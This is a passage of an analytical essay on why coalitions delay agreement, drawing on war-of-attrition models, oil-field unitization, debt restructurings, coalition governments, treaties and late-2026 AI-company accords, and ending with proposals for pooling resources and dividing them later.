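The loss does not depend on *g* because both blocs give way proportionally sooner when the pie shrinks faster. Each expects to end up with 40% of the original pie, the same as if it had given way at the start, so the contest over the extra 20% uses up 20% of the pie on average. If the shrinkage is instead read as the risk that talks end for good, the two blocs fail to agree in time in one case out of five.

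Individual contests vary widely around this average. Half end before the pie has lost 16% of its value, but in one in sixteen, the pie loses more than half. The average loss also depends on the terms. It would be 10% if the deals gave 55% and 45%, and 60% if they gave 80% and 20%. With the 80% and 20% deals, the average wait would be just over two years if the pie halved every year.

The 20% figure also depends on neither bloc having a reason to expect the other to back down first. If both believed that a particular bloc would always give way, that bloc would do so at once and neither would lose anything to delay.

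### A reputation for stubbornness

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) explains where such expectations might come from. Its model adds a small chance that a party is inflexible and will never accept less than a fixed share. A flexible party can then hold out, hoping to pass for an inflexible one.

If the two blocs are equally likely to be inflexible and each demands 60%, they give way at the same rates as before, but a flexible bloc can't hold out indefinitely. The longer a bloc holds out, the more likely it is to be inflexible. If each bloc starts with a 1% chance of being inflexible, any flexible bloc will have given way by the time the pie has shrunk to a tenth of its original size. The chance that both are inflexible and never agree is only 1 in 10,000, so almost all the loss comes from delay.

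Blocs lose much less to delay when they know which of them is more likely to be inflexible. If one bloc has a 10% chance of being inflexible and the other has a 1% chance, the second gives way immediately with a probability of 90%. The average loss is then about 2%, compared with 20% when the blocs have equal reputations.

Abreu and Gul also found that delay nearly disappears when true inflexibility is rare and the parties can choose from a wide range of demands. A party that demands a lot leaves its opponent little to gain by conceding, so the opponent loses little by waiting. In equilibrium, the greedy party concedes more slowly, which makes holding out weaker evidence that it is inflexible. To make up for this, it has to concede at the very start with high probability. Equally matched parties avoid that position by each demanding about half.

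The 20% loss applies to disputes with few possible settlements. Two blocs haggling over money can agree on an amount between their demands, but they may find it harder to compromise if they have to choose between two sets of rules for the pooled resources.

### Who pays to end a crisis

Governments have often let a large deficit or runaway inflation continue long after everyone could see that it had to end. In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, Alesina and Drazen (1989) explain this as a war of attrition over who will pay. In their model, two groups know that taxes must rise to stop the growth of government debt. Until they settle, the government covers part of its deficit by wasteful means such as printing money, which hurts both groups. The group that gives way pays more than half of the new taxes from then on. Each group knows how much the delay hurts its own members, but not how much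 it hurts the other group.

Each group starts out hoping that the other is in serious trouble and will soon concede. A group in serious trouble would concede early, so each month without a concession makes it more likely that the other group can hold out. Eventually one group decides that the other is too unlikely to concede soon to justify what it loses by waiting.

The groups settle sooner if waiting hurts more, and later if the burden of the settlement is more unequal. If they have to share the burden equally, they settle at once. A single decision-maker, such as a unified rival, would also act at once, because it would bear the whole burden in any case. Differences between the groups cause delay only if the groups don't know which of them is suffering most. If everyone knew, that group would give way immediately.

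Alesina and Drazen based the model on several historical cases. After the First World War, parties in France, Germany and Italy agreed that deficits had to fall. The right wanted proportional income taxes and indirect taxes, while the left wanted progressive income taxes and capital levies. The French programme that succeeded in 1926 was much like one that had failed in 1924. Israel's successful plan of July 1985 included many measures its government had earlier rejected. Britain, where the Conservatives dominated after the war, stabilised quickly.

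These cases inspired the model, so they can't also be used to test it. In *Who Adjusts and When?*, Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006) studied a much larger sample of countries and found that stabilisations were more likely during crises, after a new government took office, and under strong governments or executives that faced fewer constraints. The finding about crises supports the idea that parties concede sooner when waiting does more harm. The other findings are less encouraging for a value-diverse coalition, because they suggest that stalemates often end when one side becomes strong enough to overrule the other, and a coalition of voluntary members has no side that can do this.

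### Longer futures and harder bargaining

Many political scientists had argued that a long future together helps states keep agreements, since each can punish the other later for cheating. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, pointed out that a long future also gives states more reason to hold out for good terms, because whoever wins them will benefit for longer.

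In Fearon's model, two states fight a war of attrition over which of two treaties to sign, and then have to enforce the one they choose. If the treaties divide the gains 60 to 40, the expected delay is 1/(4*r*), where *r* is the rate at which the states discount the future. This is the same formula as for the shrinking pie, with impatience in place of the rival. As the states' concern for the future approaches their concern for the present, *r* approaches zero and the delay grows without limit. Other costs of going without an agreement shorten the delay. If each state also suffers losses during the talks equal to half the two states' combined gains from cooperation over the same period, the expected delay falls to 1/(9*r*).

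Fearon acknowledges that states could usually divide the gains in many more than two ways. But a government may have to win over ministries and interest groups at home before changing its offer, so it makes few new offers and holds its position between them. Fearon cites research on labor strikes that found war-of-attrition models tended to fit the data better than models with a smooth series of offers.

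This problem is extreme for principals who are deciding how to use most of the world's resources, because a better share might last indefinitely. Without a rival, patient principals could hold out for a very long time. A growing rival gives them a reason to settle, since it reduces what is left to divide.

But if the rival keeps eroding the gains after the parties sign, the agreement becomes harder to enforce. Suppose a member gets 40 a year under the agreement, could take 120 a year by cheating, and would get nothing once caught. The member does better by cheating if the gains shrink by more than a third before the others notice. If the gains halve every year, the others have seven months to detect the cheating. If they halve every 3.6 months, the others have about two.

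Fearon also observes that states have no reason to bargain hard over a treaty they expect to collapse. Long arguments over terms may therefore be a sign that the parties expect the agreement to last.

### When everyone expects to do better later

Parties may also wait because each is too optimistic about its future bargaining power. In the model in *Waiting to settle* (Ali, 2006), a randomly chosen party proposes a division in each round, and the division takes effect only if all the others accept it. Being the proposer is valuable, and each party overestimates its chance of being chosen. They all know that they disagree about these chances.

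In one of Ali's examples, three parties have five rounds to agree on how to split a pie that loses 43% of its value each round. Each party is certain that it will be the next proposer. The table works backwards from the last round, when the other two will accept any offer from the proposer.

| Round | Share each of the other two demands | Share left for the proposer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 100% | Agreement |
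| 4 | 57% | None, as the demands exceed the pie | Delay |
| 3 | 32% | 35% | Agreement |
| 2 | 20% | 60% | Agreement |
| 1 | 34% | 32% | Delay |

In the first round, each of the three parties expects to be the proposer in the second round and to keep 60% of the smaller pie, which equals 34% of the present one. The first-round proposer would have to give each of the other two that much to get their agreement. This would leave it only 32%, so it prefers to wait. All three know that they will agree in the next round, but the delay still loses them 43% of the pie.

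Two parties don't have this problem if the talks can go on for long enough. Three or more parties have it only if they are so optimistic that their estimates of their own chances of proposing add up to more than 200%, when the true chances add up to 100%. The loss also depends on the time between offers. Under Ali's formula, the loss for three completely optimistic parties in long talks is at most 17% if each round shrinks the pie by a tenth, and at most 2% if each round shrinks it by a hundredth.

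Larger groups need to meet much more often to get the same protection. With a hundred completely optimistic parties, the upper limit is still 50% when each round shrinks the pie by a hundredth, and it falls to 9% only when each round shrinks the pie by a thousandth. Ali also finds that majority rule can be more efficient than unanimity among optimistic parties.

The parties in Ali's model never change their beliefs, but earlier work by Muhamet Yildiz, which Ali discusses, covers parties whose beliefs change over time. A party may then wait for events to persuade the others, and more frequent offers do not remove this kind of delay. Two blocs that each expect their own AI programme to pull ahead next year would have this reason to delay a deal.

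### Strategic and procedural delay

A faster-growing rival makes parties in a war of attrition give way sooner, but it does not shorten procedural delay, which is the time that drafting, checking, deliberating and ratifying take even when no one is stalling. The table compares the 60/40 contest with a procedure that always takes a year.

| Time for the pie to halve | Average wait in the contest | Loss from the contest | Loss from a one-year procedure | Loss from both |
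|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4.3 months | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| 3.6 months | 1.3 months | 20% | 90% | 92% |

Against the faster rival, the procedure causes far more loss than the haggling. Shortening the procedure to a month would cut the loss it causes from 90% to 18%, while removing the haggling would reduce the combined loss by only two percentage points.

These figures assume two parties and a pie that shrinks by a constant proportion. Whether it shrinks that way depends on how the rival's share of the world's resources changes. Many parties with vetoes can take much longer to agree, as Miettinen and Vanberg's model of public commitments shows. The constant 20% also assumes that the two parties know how fast the pie is shrinking, bear the loss equally and act as soon as they decide to give way.

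Parties who underestimate the rival hold out too long. If they believe the pie is halving every year when it is really halving every 3.6 months, they wait 4.3 months on average and lose 45% of it. In general, parties who act on a fraction *k* of the true rate lose 1/(1 + 4*k*) of the pie. They lose a third if they act on half the true rate, and 71% if they act on a tenth of it. The same formula applies to negotiators who know the true rate but personally bear only a fraction *k* of the loss. A leader who expects to leave office before the rival becomes dangerous might be in this position.

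A slow response adds a fixed delay to the strategic delay. If a bloc needs three months to get approval for a concession, the average loss rises from 20% to 33% when the pie halves every year, and from 20% to 55% when it halves every 3.6 months.

Some negotiators can't adjust their position to the time remaining. In *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (Wittbrodt, 2026), one side keeps proposing the deal it prefers, and the other applies the same rule for accepting it in every round, however close the deadline. A committee with a fixed mandate might behave like the second side. The mandate can strengthen its position, because the committee can credibly refuse a last-minute ultimatum. The two sides may still agree at once, but in one equilibrium the committee sometimes rejects the first offer. With a 60/40 split, it does so a third of the time, and if both sides are patient enough, this figure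 does not depend on how much they lose from delay. Delay is less of a problem when the parties can fine-tune their offers with side payments.

Unequal exposure to the rival does not necessarily lengthen the talks. Suppose one bloc loses a tenth as much from waiting as the other, both know it, and each has a 1% chance of being inflexible. In Abreu and Gul's model, the more exposed bloc has a 98% chance of giving way immediately. The blocs lose almost no time, but the less exposed one gets better terms.

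If nobody knows who is sheltered from the rival's growth, the blocs are in the position of Alesina and Drazen's two groups, and each has a reason to act as if that growth hardly troubled it. The rival could prolong the talks by quietly promising a few principals protection, because the others could not tell who would lose little by waiting.

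## How long agreements have taken in practice

Negotiations over shared resources have lasted from a day to several decades. American oil fields provide some of the best evidence on why the length varies, because owners of many fields faced a similar problem under different consent rules. They also had good reason to hurry, since they lost oil while they negotiated.

### Why oil companies need a joint plan

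An oil reservoir often lies beneath land with many owners, who lease drilling rights to different companies. Under the American rule of capture, oil belongs to whoever pumps it out, even if it flowed in from under a neighbour's land. Each company therefore drills quickly to get the oil before the others do. This rush wastes money on unnecessary wells and releases the underground pressure that pushes oil to the surface, so much of the oil stays trapped.

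The most complete remedy is unitization, in which one company operates the whole field and all the companies share the net revenue. *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1985) cites trade-press estimates from the 1940s that early unitization would raise recovery two- to fivefold. Those estimates apply only to fields where dissolved gas drives the oil upwards. Partly unitized fields also did fairly well, recovering 39% of their oil by a 1957 estimate, compared with 44% in fully unitized fields.

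Even so, Libecap and Wiggins (1984) report in *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool* that only 12 of some 3,000 American fields were fully unitized by 1947. The table, from their 1985 paper, shows how much of three states' oil later came from units covering a whole field.

| State | Consent needed | When companies could form a unit | 1948 | 1960 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (mostly federal land) | Majority | Before drilling | 58% | 64% | 82% |
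| Oklahoma | 85% from 1945, 63% from 1951 | After developing the field | 9% | 24% | 38% |
| Texas | Everyone | After developing the field | 0% | 7% | 20% |

Texas started from zero partly because its antitrust laws effectively banned units until 1949.

### What the companies disagreed about

Libecap and Wiggins blame private information above all. Companies in a unit divide its revenue according to what each lease was worth beforehand, which depends on how much oil lies under it and how easily the oil flows. Each company learns about its own part of the reservoir by drilling, but its engineers have to guess what lies between the wells, and the other companies have little reason to trust the guess. In talks over the Prentice field in west Texas, estimates of the rock's porosity differed by 60% to 100%. Such disagreements helped delay a deal for nine years.

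The companies also couldn't correct the shares after signing, because a unit operator closes some wells and uses others to inject water or gas, and nobody can tell afterwards which lease the oil came from. A company that expected new data to raise the value of its lease therefore had a reason to wait.

Suppose a field is worth $100 million if the companies unitize now and $90 million if they wait. A company with a 2% share would get $2 million now. If waiting raises its share to 2.5%, it gets $2.25 million, while the others lose $10.25 million in total. A company with 40% of the field would gain from waiting only if its share rose above 44.4%. Small companies with productive leases were therefore most likely to hold out, and large companies usually wanted an early deal.

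Companies found it easier to agree as a field emptied, because they had less to argue about and better data on what remained. By then they had lost much of what unitization could have saved.

### How long the talks took

Wiggins and Libecap used company records to follow negotiations over seven units, which took between four and nine years (Libecap 2018, in *Douglass C. North*). In five of the seven cases, the final unit covered less land than the companies had first discussed, and one covered only 30% of its field.

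An incomplete unit can be expensive. Companies in the Slaughter field in west Texas failed to agree on a single unit and ended up with 28 separate areas. They spent about $156 million drilling 427 injection wells along the boundaries. Libecap and Wiggins found that the wells' only purpose was to stop oil from moving between the areas.

Oklahoma forced companies in the West Cement Medrano field into a unit soon after the 1945 law passed. By 1951, the field was producing 70,000 barrels a day more than it would have without the unit. The extra oil was worth $180,000 a day, or about $66 million a year. The operator raised output mainly by closing wells that released too much gas and pumping gas back into the ground.

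Prudhoe Bay in Alaska shows that signing a deal doesn't always end the dispute. Companies discovered the field in 1968 and negotiated for more than eight years before dividing it into one area for oil, led by BP, and another for gas, led by ARCO. Owners of oil wanted to pump the gas back down to push out more oil, while owners of gas wanted to sell it. The companies amended the agreement at least seven times in the 1980s and 1990s, and the conflict ended only with BP's takeover of ARCO, agreed in 1999.

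*Regulatory Remedies to the Common Pool* (Smith and Libecap, 2001) shows that when a field contains both oil and gas, there may be no plan for a single unit that leaves every owner better off than some other arrangement would. In that case, an owner may have a sound reason to refuse, rather than refusing by mistake or as a tactic, and a law that forces the owners into a unit harms at least one of them. Of all the oil disputes, this is the closest to a disagreement about what resources are for.

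### The voting rule and the timing

The gap between Texas and Oklahoma fits the theory that giving everyone a veto causes delay. In a random sample of 261 Oklahoma units, 134 went ahead with only 67% to 99% approval. A veto could have blocked or shrunk about half the units in the sample, although some owners might have objected less if their vote had been decisive.

After adjusting for the size and age of the fields, Libecap and Wiggins estimate that Oklahoma's rules raised the unitized share of its output 37 percentage points above Texas's on average, but only 14 points above it in 1975. Federal policy raised Wyoming's share by about 58 points. Because the comparison covers only three states, these estimates may reflect other differences between them.

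A majority rule cannot explain all of Wyoming's lead, because talks over federal fields that companies had already developed also dragged on and often broke down, as they did in Texas and Oklahoma. Wyoming's largest field, Salt Creek, had no unit until 1939, 22 years after its discovery, though federal law did not provide for units before 1930.

On new federal land, companies usually formed a unit within six months of identifying a promising area. None of them knew where the oil was, so they could agree to share costs and revenue by acreage without knowing who would benefit most. A lease earned revenue only once drilling had proved that it held oil, so the owners of rich leases didn't have to subsidise poor ones. The government also encouraged companies to join by not counting land in a unit towards its limit on how much a company could lease in each state.

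Timing therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the voting rule. Members of a coalition with different values may not yet know which of their assets will be most valuable, which should help them agree on shares. But they already know a good deal about what they want, which could make agreement harder.

Small producers in Texas defeated repeated attempts over 26 years to pass a compulsory unitization law. State rules let them drill more wells per acre than large companies, an advantage they would have lost in a unit. Oklahoma had fewer small producers, and after an attempt to repeal its law failed in 1947, it lowered the required consent from 85% to 63% with little controversy. *Land Tenure Patterns and Unitization* argues that the influence of large and small companies only partly explains why the two states' laws differ, and that patterns of land ownership also matter.

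By 1985, Texas was the only oil-producing state without a compulsory unitization law, but Weaver (1986) describes how it still achieved substantial unitization. A veto can therefore slow agreement a great deal without preventing it.

### Quicker deals that settled less

Oil companies could agree much faster if they only limited how much each of them pumped. Such quotas let them keep their own leases without settling what each lease was worth. Libecap and Wiggins compared attempts to agree on quotas in five large fields discovered between 1926 and 1930.

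| Field | Companies | Equivalent number of equal-sized companies | Time from discovery to a private deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yates | 6 | 1.9 | 2 months |
| Oklahoma City | 18 | 5.0 | 1 month |
| Hendrick | 18 | 10.0 | None completed |
| Seminole | 27 | 14.0 | None completed |
| East Texas | 147 | 64.6 | None completed |

The third column shows how concentrated ownership was. Oklahoma City and Hendrick both had 18 companies, but a few large ones controlled a larger share of Oklahoma City than of Hendrick. This suggests that a coalition with thousands of members could still agree quickly if a few of them held most of its resources.

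The companies at Yates kept to their deal. At Oklahoma City, compliance was good until small operators began to break the rules and the state had to step in. In East Texas, limits on output worked only while troops occupied the field in 1931 and under federal controls in 1933.

Companies at Hendrick meanwhile drilled one well for every ten acres, though one for every eighty would have drained the reservoir quickly. They spent $3.8 million on extra storage tanks in the first five months of 1928. Nearby Yates could produce more oil, but its storage cost only $274,000.

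### Creditors and governments

When a government can't repay its bonds, it asks the holders to accept less. The economists Tamon Asonuma and Christoph Trebesch studied such restructurings from 1978 to 2010. Those that began before the government missed a payment took about a year on average, while those that began afterward took about five years.

Argentina defaulted in December 2001 and took more than 14 years to settle with its main holdout creditors. It could not change the payment terms of its bonds without each holder's consent. In early 2005, holders of 76% of the debt accepted new bonds worth roughly a third of what they were owed, and a second offer in 2010 raised the total to about 93%. Some of the remaining holders sued, and a New York court barred Argentina from paying those who had settled unless it also paid those who had not. In 2016, the main holdouts agreed to accept about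 75% of their full claims, far more than the holders who had settled early received. Argentina was shut out of international bond markets for most of those years.

Greece avoided most of this problem by changing the rule. European leaders announced a first plan for private creditors in July 2011, and the two sides argued over the terms for seven months. In February 2012, the Greek parliament passed a law that let two-thirds of the votes, weighted by the value of the bonds, bind all holders of bonds issued under Greek law. Greece made its final offer the next day and exchanged those bonds 17 days later. But it had no such power over bonds issued under foreign law, and it repaid in full some of the holders who refused.

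Coalition governments are a closer parallel to principals with different values, because parties bargain over policy as well as posts. Belgium went 541 days without a new government after its election of June 2010. Forming a government required only a majority in parliament, but the parties also wanted to change the constitution, which required a two-thirds majority. Dutch-speaking and French-speaking parties disagreed over how much power to move to the regions and over voting rights around Brussels. Eight parties settled these disputes after 485 days, and six of them took another 56 days to agree on a budget and take office. They reached the budget deal one day after a rating agency downgraded Belgium's debt, which fits the idea that parties give way sooner when delay does them more harm.

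The Dutch talks of 2021 and 2022 make it easier to separate the kinds of delay. After the election in March 2021, the parties spent 197 days choosing coalition partners. One obstacle was the reluctance of the liberal party D66 to govern with the ChristenUnie, a Christian party with opposing views on euthanasia and other medical questions. The four parties from the previous government then took 76 days to write a programme and another 26 to take office. So choosing partners took about two-thirds of the 299 days, and much of that was strategic delay. At most a third of the total was procedural.

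In both countries, the old government stayed on as a caretaker and most public services continued as usual, so waiting did less harm than it would do to principals with no agreement to fall back on.

### Two treaties

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea sets rules for shipping, fishing, seabed mining and other uses of the oceans. Governments began negotiating it in December 1973 and adopted the text in April 1982, by 130 votes to 4 with 17 abstentions. They had agreed to seek consensus before voting and to treat the whole text as one package, so a dispute on one subject could hold up all the others.

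The United States voted against the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, mainly because of its rules on seabed mining. The treaty needed 60 ratifications and came into force only in November 1994, after governments had agreed to rewrite those rules. The talks took more than eight years, and the treaty took another twelve and a half to come into force. Much of that wait was strategic, because several rich countries stayed out until they got better terms.

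Coastal states acted to protect their fishing grounds before the treaty was agreed. Iceland claimed a 200-nautical-mile zone in 1975 and Canada did so in 1977, when overfishing was already depleting several valuable stocks. Delay in reaching a general agreement does less damage if the parties can take the most urgent steps alone.

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is a standard example of a fast treaty. Governments began formal talks on it in December 1986 and signed it in September 1987. It came into force in January 1989, once at least eleven countries together accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it. No single country had a veto, and members agreed to stop trading in those chemicals with countries that stayed out.

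The talks look much slower if counted from 1974, when scientists first warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. The American chemical industry resisted controls for years, until it had substitutes to sell and wanted foreign competitors to face the same limits. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and China and India joined only after richer countries had promised a fund to help with the costs. Negotiators could therefore write the treaty in nine months only because earlier events had removed much of the opposition.

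### An agreement in one day

The rescue of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) took about a day. By September 1998, the fund had lost about 90% of its capital since the start of the year. Its main creditors feared that a collapse would force everyone to sell similar investments at once. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought them together on the evening of 22 September but put in no money. The next morning, a group including Warren Buffett offered to buy the fund, but the offer expired around midday.

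By that evening, 14 banks had agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund. Eleven of them paid $300 million each and three paid less. Bear Stearns, which handled the fund's trades, refused to contribute. This raised the others' bill but couldn't block the deal, because they had enough money without it. They completed the deal five days later.

These banks had advantages that a large coalition would lack. There were few of them, they all wanted to avoid losing money, and they could see that the fund would fail within days. They also had a neutral host and a simple formula of roughly equal payments.

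### AI agreements in late 2026

Recent announcements of cooperation between AI companies and governments are at very different stages. President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised internal safety controls, independent audits and oversight by their boards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports plans for a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

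The task force in charge of the accord adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The accord contained no dates until 3 December, 65 days after the signing (Faisal 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). By the end of December, each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Control standards and board reviews are due in January (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

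The accord's terms are not legally binding, and Faisal notes that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed them up as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

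Six competitors signed the same text, which is some evidence that AI companies can agree on common procedures. But they didn't pool resources or accept a limit on growth. Like the oil companies' quotas, the accord didn't address the hardest questions about ownership and shares, so it shows little about how long those would take to settle.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic could do this at once because it needed nobody else's consent, but the delay doesn't bind any other company.

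On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The companies would have to bargain over these limits. OpenAI suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. His objection may be correct, but the choice of measure also affects who gains from a deal, which is why oil companies had similar arguments about how to measure a lease.

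Britain's plan is at an earlier stage. Also on 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. If countries sign it, they will still have to decide whether it is binding and how to check that others comply.

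### Comparing the durations

The table separates the time parties took to agree from the time the agreement took to come into effect. The last column is a judgement about the main cause of delay, since negotiators who are stalling often say they need more time to study the details.

| Case | Whose consent it needed | Time to agree | Time from agreement to effect | Main kind of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
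| New units on federal oil land | A majority | Usually under 6 months | – | Procedural |
| Seven oil-field units | Each company that joined | 4 to 9 years | – | Strategic |
| Prudhoe Bay | The field's owners | Over 8 years | – | Strategic |
| Argentina's bonds | Each bondholder | 3 years for 76% of the debt, 14 for the main holdouts | Weeks to months | Strategic |
| Greece's bonds | Two-thirds of votes | 7 months to the final offer | 17 days | Both |
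| Belgium, 2010–11 | Two-thirds of parliament for the reforms | 485 days for the reforms | 56 days to a government | Strategic |
| Netherlands, 2021–22 | A majority of parliament | 273 days | 26 days | About two-thirds strategic |
| Law of the Sea | Consensus if possible, then 60 ratifications | 8 years | 12½ years | Both |
| Montreal Protocol | 11 countries with two-thirds of consumption | 9 months | 15 months | Procedural |
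| LTCM | Each bank that paid | 1 day | 5 days | Little of either |
| White House AI accord | Each company that signed | – | 65 days to set deadlines, not binding | Procedural |

An average of these figures would mean little. Argentina and Belgium are famous because they took so long, and LTCM and the Montreal Protocol because they succeeded. Lists of completed deals also leave out failed negotiations, which have no final duration to include. The seven oil-field units took four to nine years, but most American fields in 1947 had no complete unit. The state-wide oil figures and the comparison by Asonuma and Trebesch are less open to this problem because they cover many cases not picked for being unusual.

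Most of these parties also differed over shares more than over ultimate values. Oil companies and bondholders all wanted money, and they still took years to agree. Principals who disagree about what the future should contain could take longer, or find more to trade because they want different things. The Belgian and Dutch parties disagreed on principle and eventually governed together, but they were bargaining over only a few years in office and could reopen most questions at the next election.

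## Agreeing to pool resources now and divide them later

Principals who want different things can pool their resources without first agreeing on how to use what they acquire together. They do need a rule for sharing it. This is the best reply to the claim that a coalition with diverse values must be slow to agree. Companies on new federal oil land did something similar when they agreed to share revenue by acreage before anyone had found the oil.

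### Three principals and one fund

Suppose one principal wants to protect wilderness, a second wants to cure diseases and a third wants to build a religious community. Each has 10 units of resources and could turn them into 20 over the next few years by working alone. If they put all 30 into a joint fund, they can take on larger projects and the fund grows to 90. They agree that each will own a third of the result and can use that share however they like.

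Each ends up with 30 instead of 20, whatever it cares about. If they had tried to write a joint spending plan first, they would have had to weigh forests against hospitals and temples before investing anything. They can still trade at the end, when they know more about what their shares can buy.

The plan works because money and computing power are useful for almost any purpose. Christiano thinks an AI system could do the same for a single person by first getting into a good position and later asking how the person wants to use it.

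### Christiano's procedures

The fund uses the simplest procedure Christiano suggested, in which the members of a joint venture divide the proceeds equally and bargain over their use afterwards. If the later bargaining fails, each member still has its 30. The bargaining also happens after the fund has grown, so a long argument then does less damage than one at the start.

Another option is a lottery in which one member wins control of the whole fund. The winner can then carry out a project that costs 80 without the others' agreement. A member who values resources in proportion to their amount would consider a one-in-three chance of 90 as good as a certain 30.

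Many principals do not value resources that way. Suppose a principal's satisfaction grows with the square root of what it has. A guaranteed 30 gives it a satisfaction of about 5.5, while the lottery gives it 1/3 × √90, or about 3.2 on average, the same as a guaranteed 10. The principal could get 20 by working alone, so it would refuse to join a fund that used the lottery.

A lottery can also waste opportunities for compromise. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, deep ecologists and animal welfarists each have an expected value of 50 from a winner-takes-all contest, but a compromise would guarantee each side 60. Under the compromise, the welfarists reduce animal suffering in the ways the ecologists mind least. The winner of a lottery has no reason to make such concessions unless the losers still have something to offer.

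Under Christiano's third procedure, each member spends its share freely unless enough of the others vote to overrule a particular plan. This could reassure a principal who would otherwise stay out for fear of what another member might do.

### Things that are hard to split

The members can easily divide money and computing time. But the fund might also own an asset that is worth most under one owner, such as a chip factory or a leading AI model. Each member knows only what the asset would be worth to itself. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that under this condition, no procedure can guarantee an efficient sale from a sole owner to a buyer. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer showed in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (1987) that joint ownership can remove this obstacle.

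Suppose two partners each own half of a data centre. To each of them, it could be worth anything from nothing to $100 million, with every value equally likely. They submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder takes the data centre and pays half of the winning bid to the other partner. Each partner does best by bidding two-thirds of what the data centre is worth to it, if it expects the other to do the same.

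If the data centre is worth $90 million to one partner and $30 million to the other, they bid $60 million and $20 million. The first partner wins, pays the second $30 million and nets $60 million, compared with $45 million for its half share. The second gets $30 million for a half share worth $15 million to it. Both partners bid the same fraction of their value, so the one who values the data centre more always wins. Even a partner who values it at $50 million, the least favourable position, expects to gain about $4 million by taking part.

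A sole owner knows it will be selling, so it has a reason to exaggerate how much it values the asset. A half-owner may end up buying or selling, so it risks buying at a bad price if it bids too high and selling at one if it bids too low. Because bidding wrong in either direction is risky, the partners need less of a reward to reveal who values the asset more, and the gains from the deal can cover that reward.

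The shares don't have to be exactly equal. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the two partners' shares, adding up to 1. With values spread evenly as in the example, an efficient procedure exists only if

*r*₁² + *r*₂² ≤ 2/3.

This means neither partner can own more than about 79%. The simple auction above works only up to 57.7%, because it treats both partners as half-owners and a larger owner would rather keep its share. Between those limits, the larger owner has to receive a payment before the bidding starts, and whoever calculates it has to know the distribution of values. Equal partners can always part efficiently if their values are independent and come from the same distribution.

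Adding members makes it easier to divide the resources efficiently. Cramton and colleagues found that, when values are spread evenly, 58% of the possible ways to divide ownership between two partners allow an efficient procedure, compared with 93% for four partners and 99% for six. Extra members help because, as in a market, a member who understates its interest may lose the asset to someone else. They don't help in this way when a joint project needs everyone's consent.

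The theorem is also an argument against lotteries. The US Federal Communications Commission once proposed to award mobile telephone licences by lottery. Cramton and colleagues argue that the applicants would have done better to form a group that was certain to win, and then bid for the licence among themselves. A lottery gives the licence to a single owner, and even if that owner may resell it, no procedure can guarantee that it reaches whoever values it most.

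*Dissolving multi-partnerships efficiently* (Yenmez, 2012) extends the analysis to markets with several different goods, where each participant wants one. An efficient procedure exists if everyone starts with an equal share of every good, but not if each owns a separate good. So principals may find it easier to reallocate their assets if they pool them first than if they keep their own and try to trade.

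Partners still need enough money to buy each other out, which they may not have if they put nearly everything into the fund. The theorem also assumes that a partner who sells doesn't mind what the buyer does next.

### The bargain that remains

Members who put off deciding what to use the resources for still have to agree on what share each of them gets. In the example, each principal will join only if it gets at least 20, which leaves 30 of the final 90 to argue over. An equal split is the obvious answer if they all contribute the same amount, but contributions will rarely be equal.

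Suppose the first principal puts in 20 and the other two put in 5 each. Working alone they would have 40, 10 and 10, and by pooling they would have 90 in total. Dividing the 90 in proportion to contributions gives them 60, 15 and 15. Dividing the extra 30 equally gives them 50, 20 and 20. Both rules are easy to defend, but the first principal gets 10 more under the proportional rule. It can hold out for that rule or exaggerate what it could achieve alone.

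Still, the members are arguing over one set of percentages, which is much simpler than arguing over what the world's resources should be used for. As with the oil leases, the members will probably agree sooner if they settle the shares before they know whose assets will matter most.

Growth can also favour some members' values over others. The fund might grow fastest by building on land that the first principal wants to protect, and that principal's third of the proceeds would not restore the wilderness. Wei Dai raised a related problem in the comments on Christiano's post. If people copy a rival that uses up resources, they may discover too late that their own goals required those resources. Dai then noted that this matters less if they stop copying before most of the universe's resources are gone. That does little for a principal who cares about particular places on Earth, who would need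 some limits on the fund from the start. The members would then have to bargain over ends again, though only over a few of them.

### Members who care what the others do

Christiano grants that these procedures work better among people who have similar preferences or trust each other reasonably well. One reason is that some principals also care what happens to the others' shares.

Principals who moderately dislike each other's spending can still reach a deal. Suppose the second principal considers each unit the third spends half as harmful as a unit of its own is beneficial. In the original fund with equal shares, the second gets 30 and a harm of 15, for a net 15. If the three stay apart, it gets 20 and a harm of 10, for a net 10. The second still gains by joining, because the third would have resources to spend in either case.

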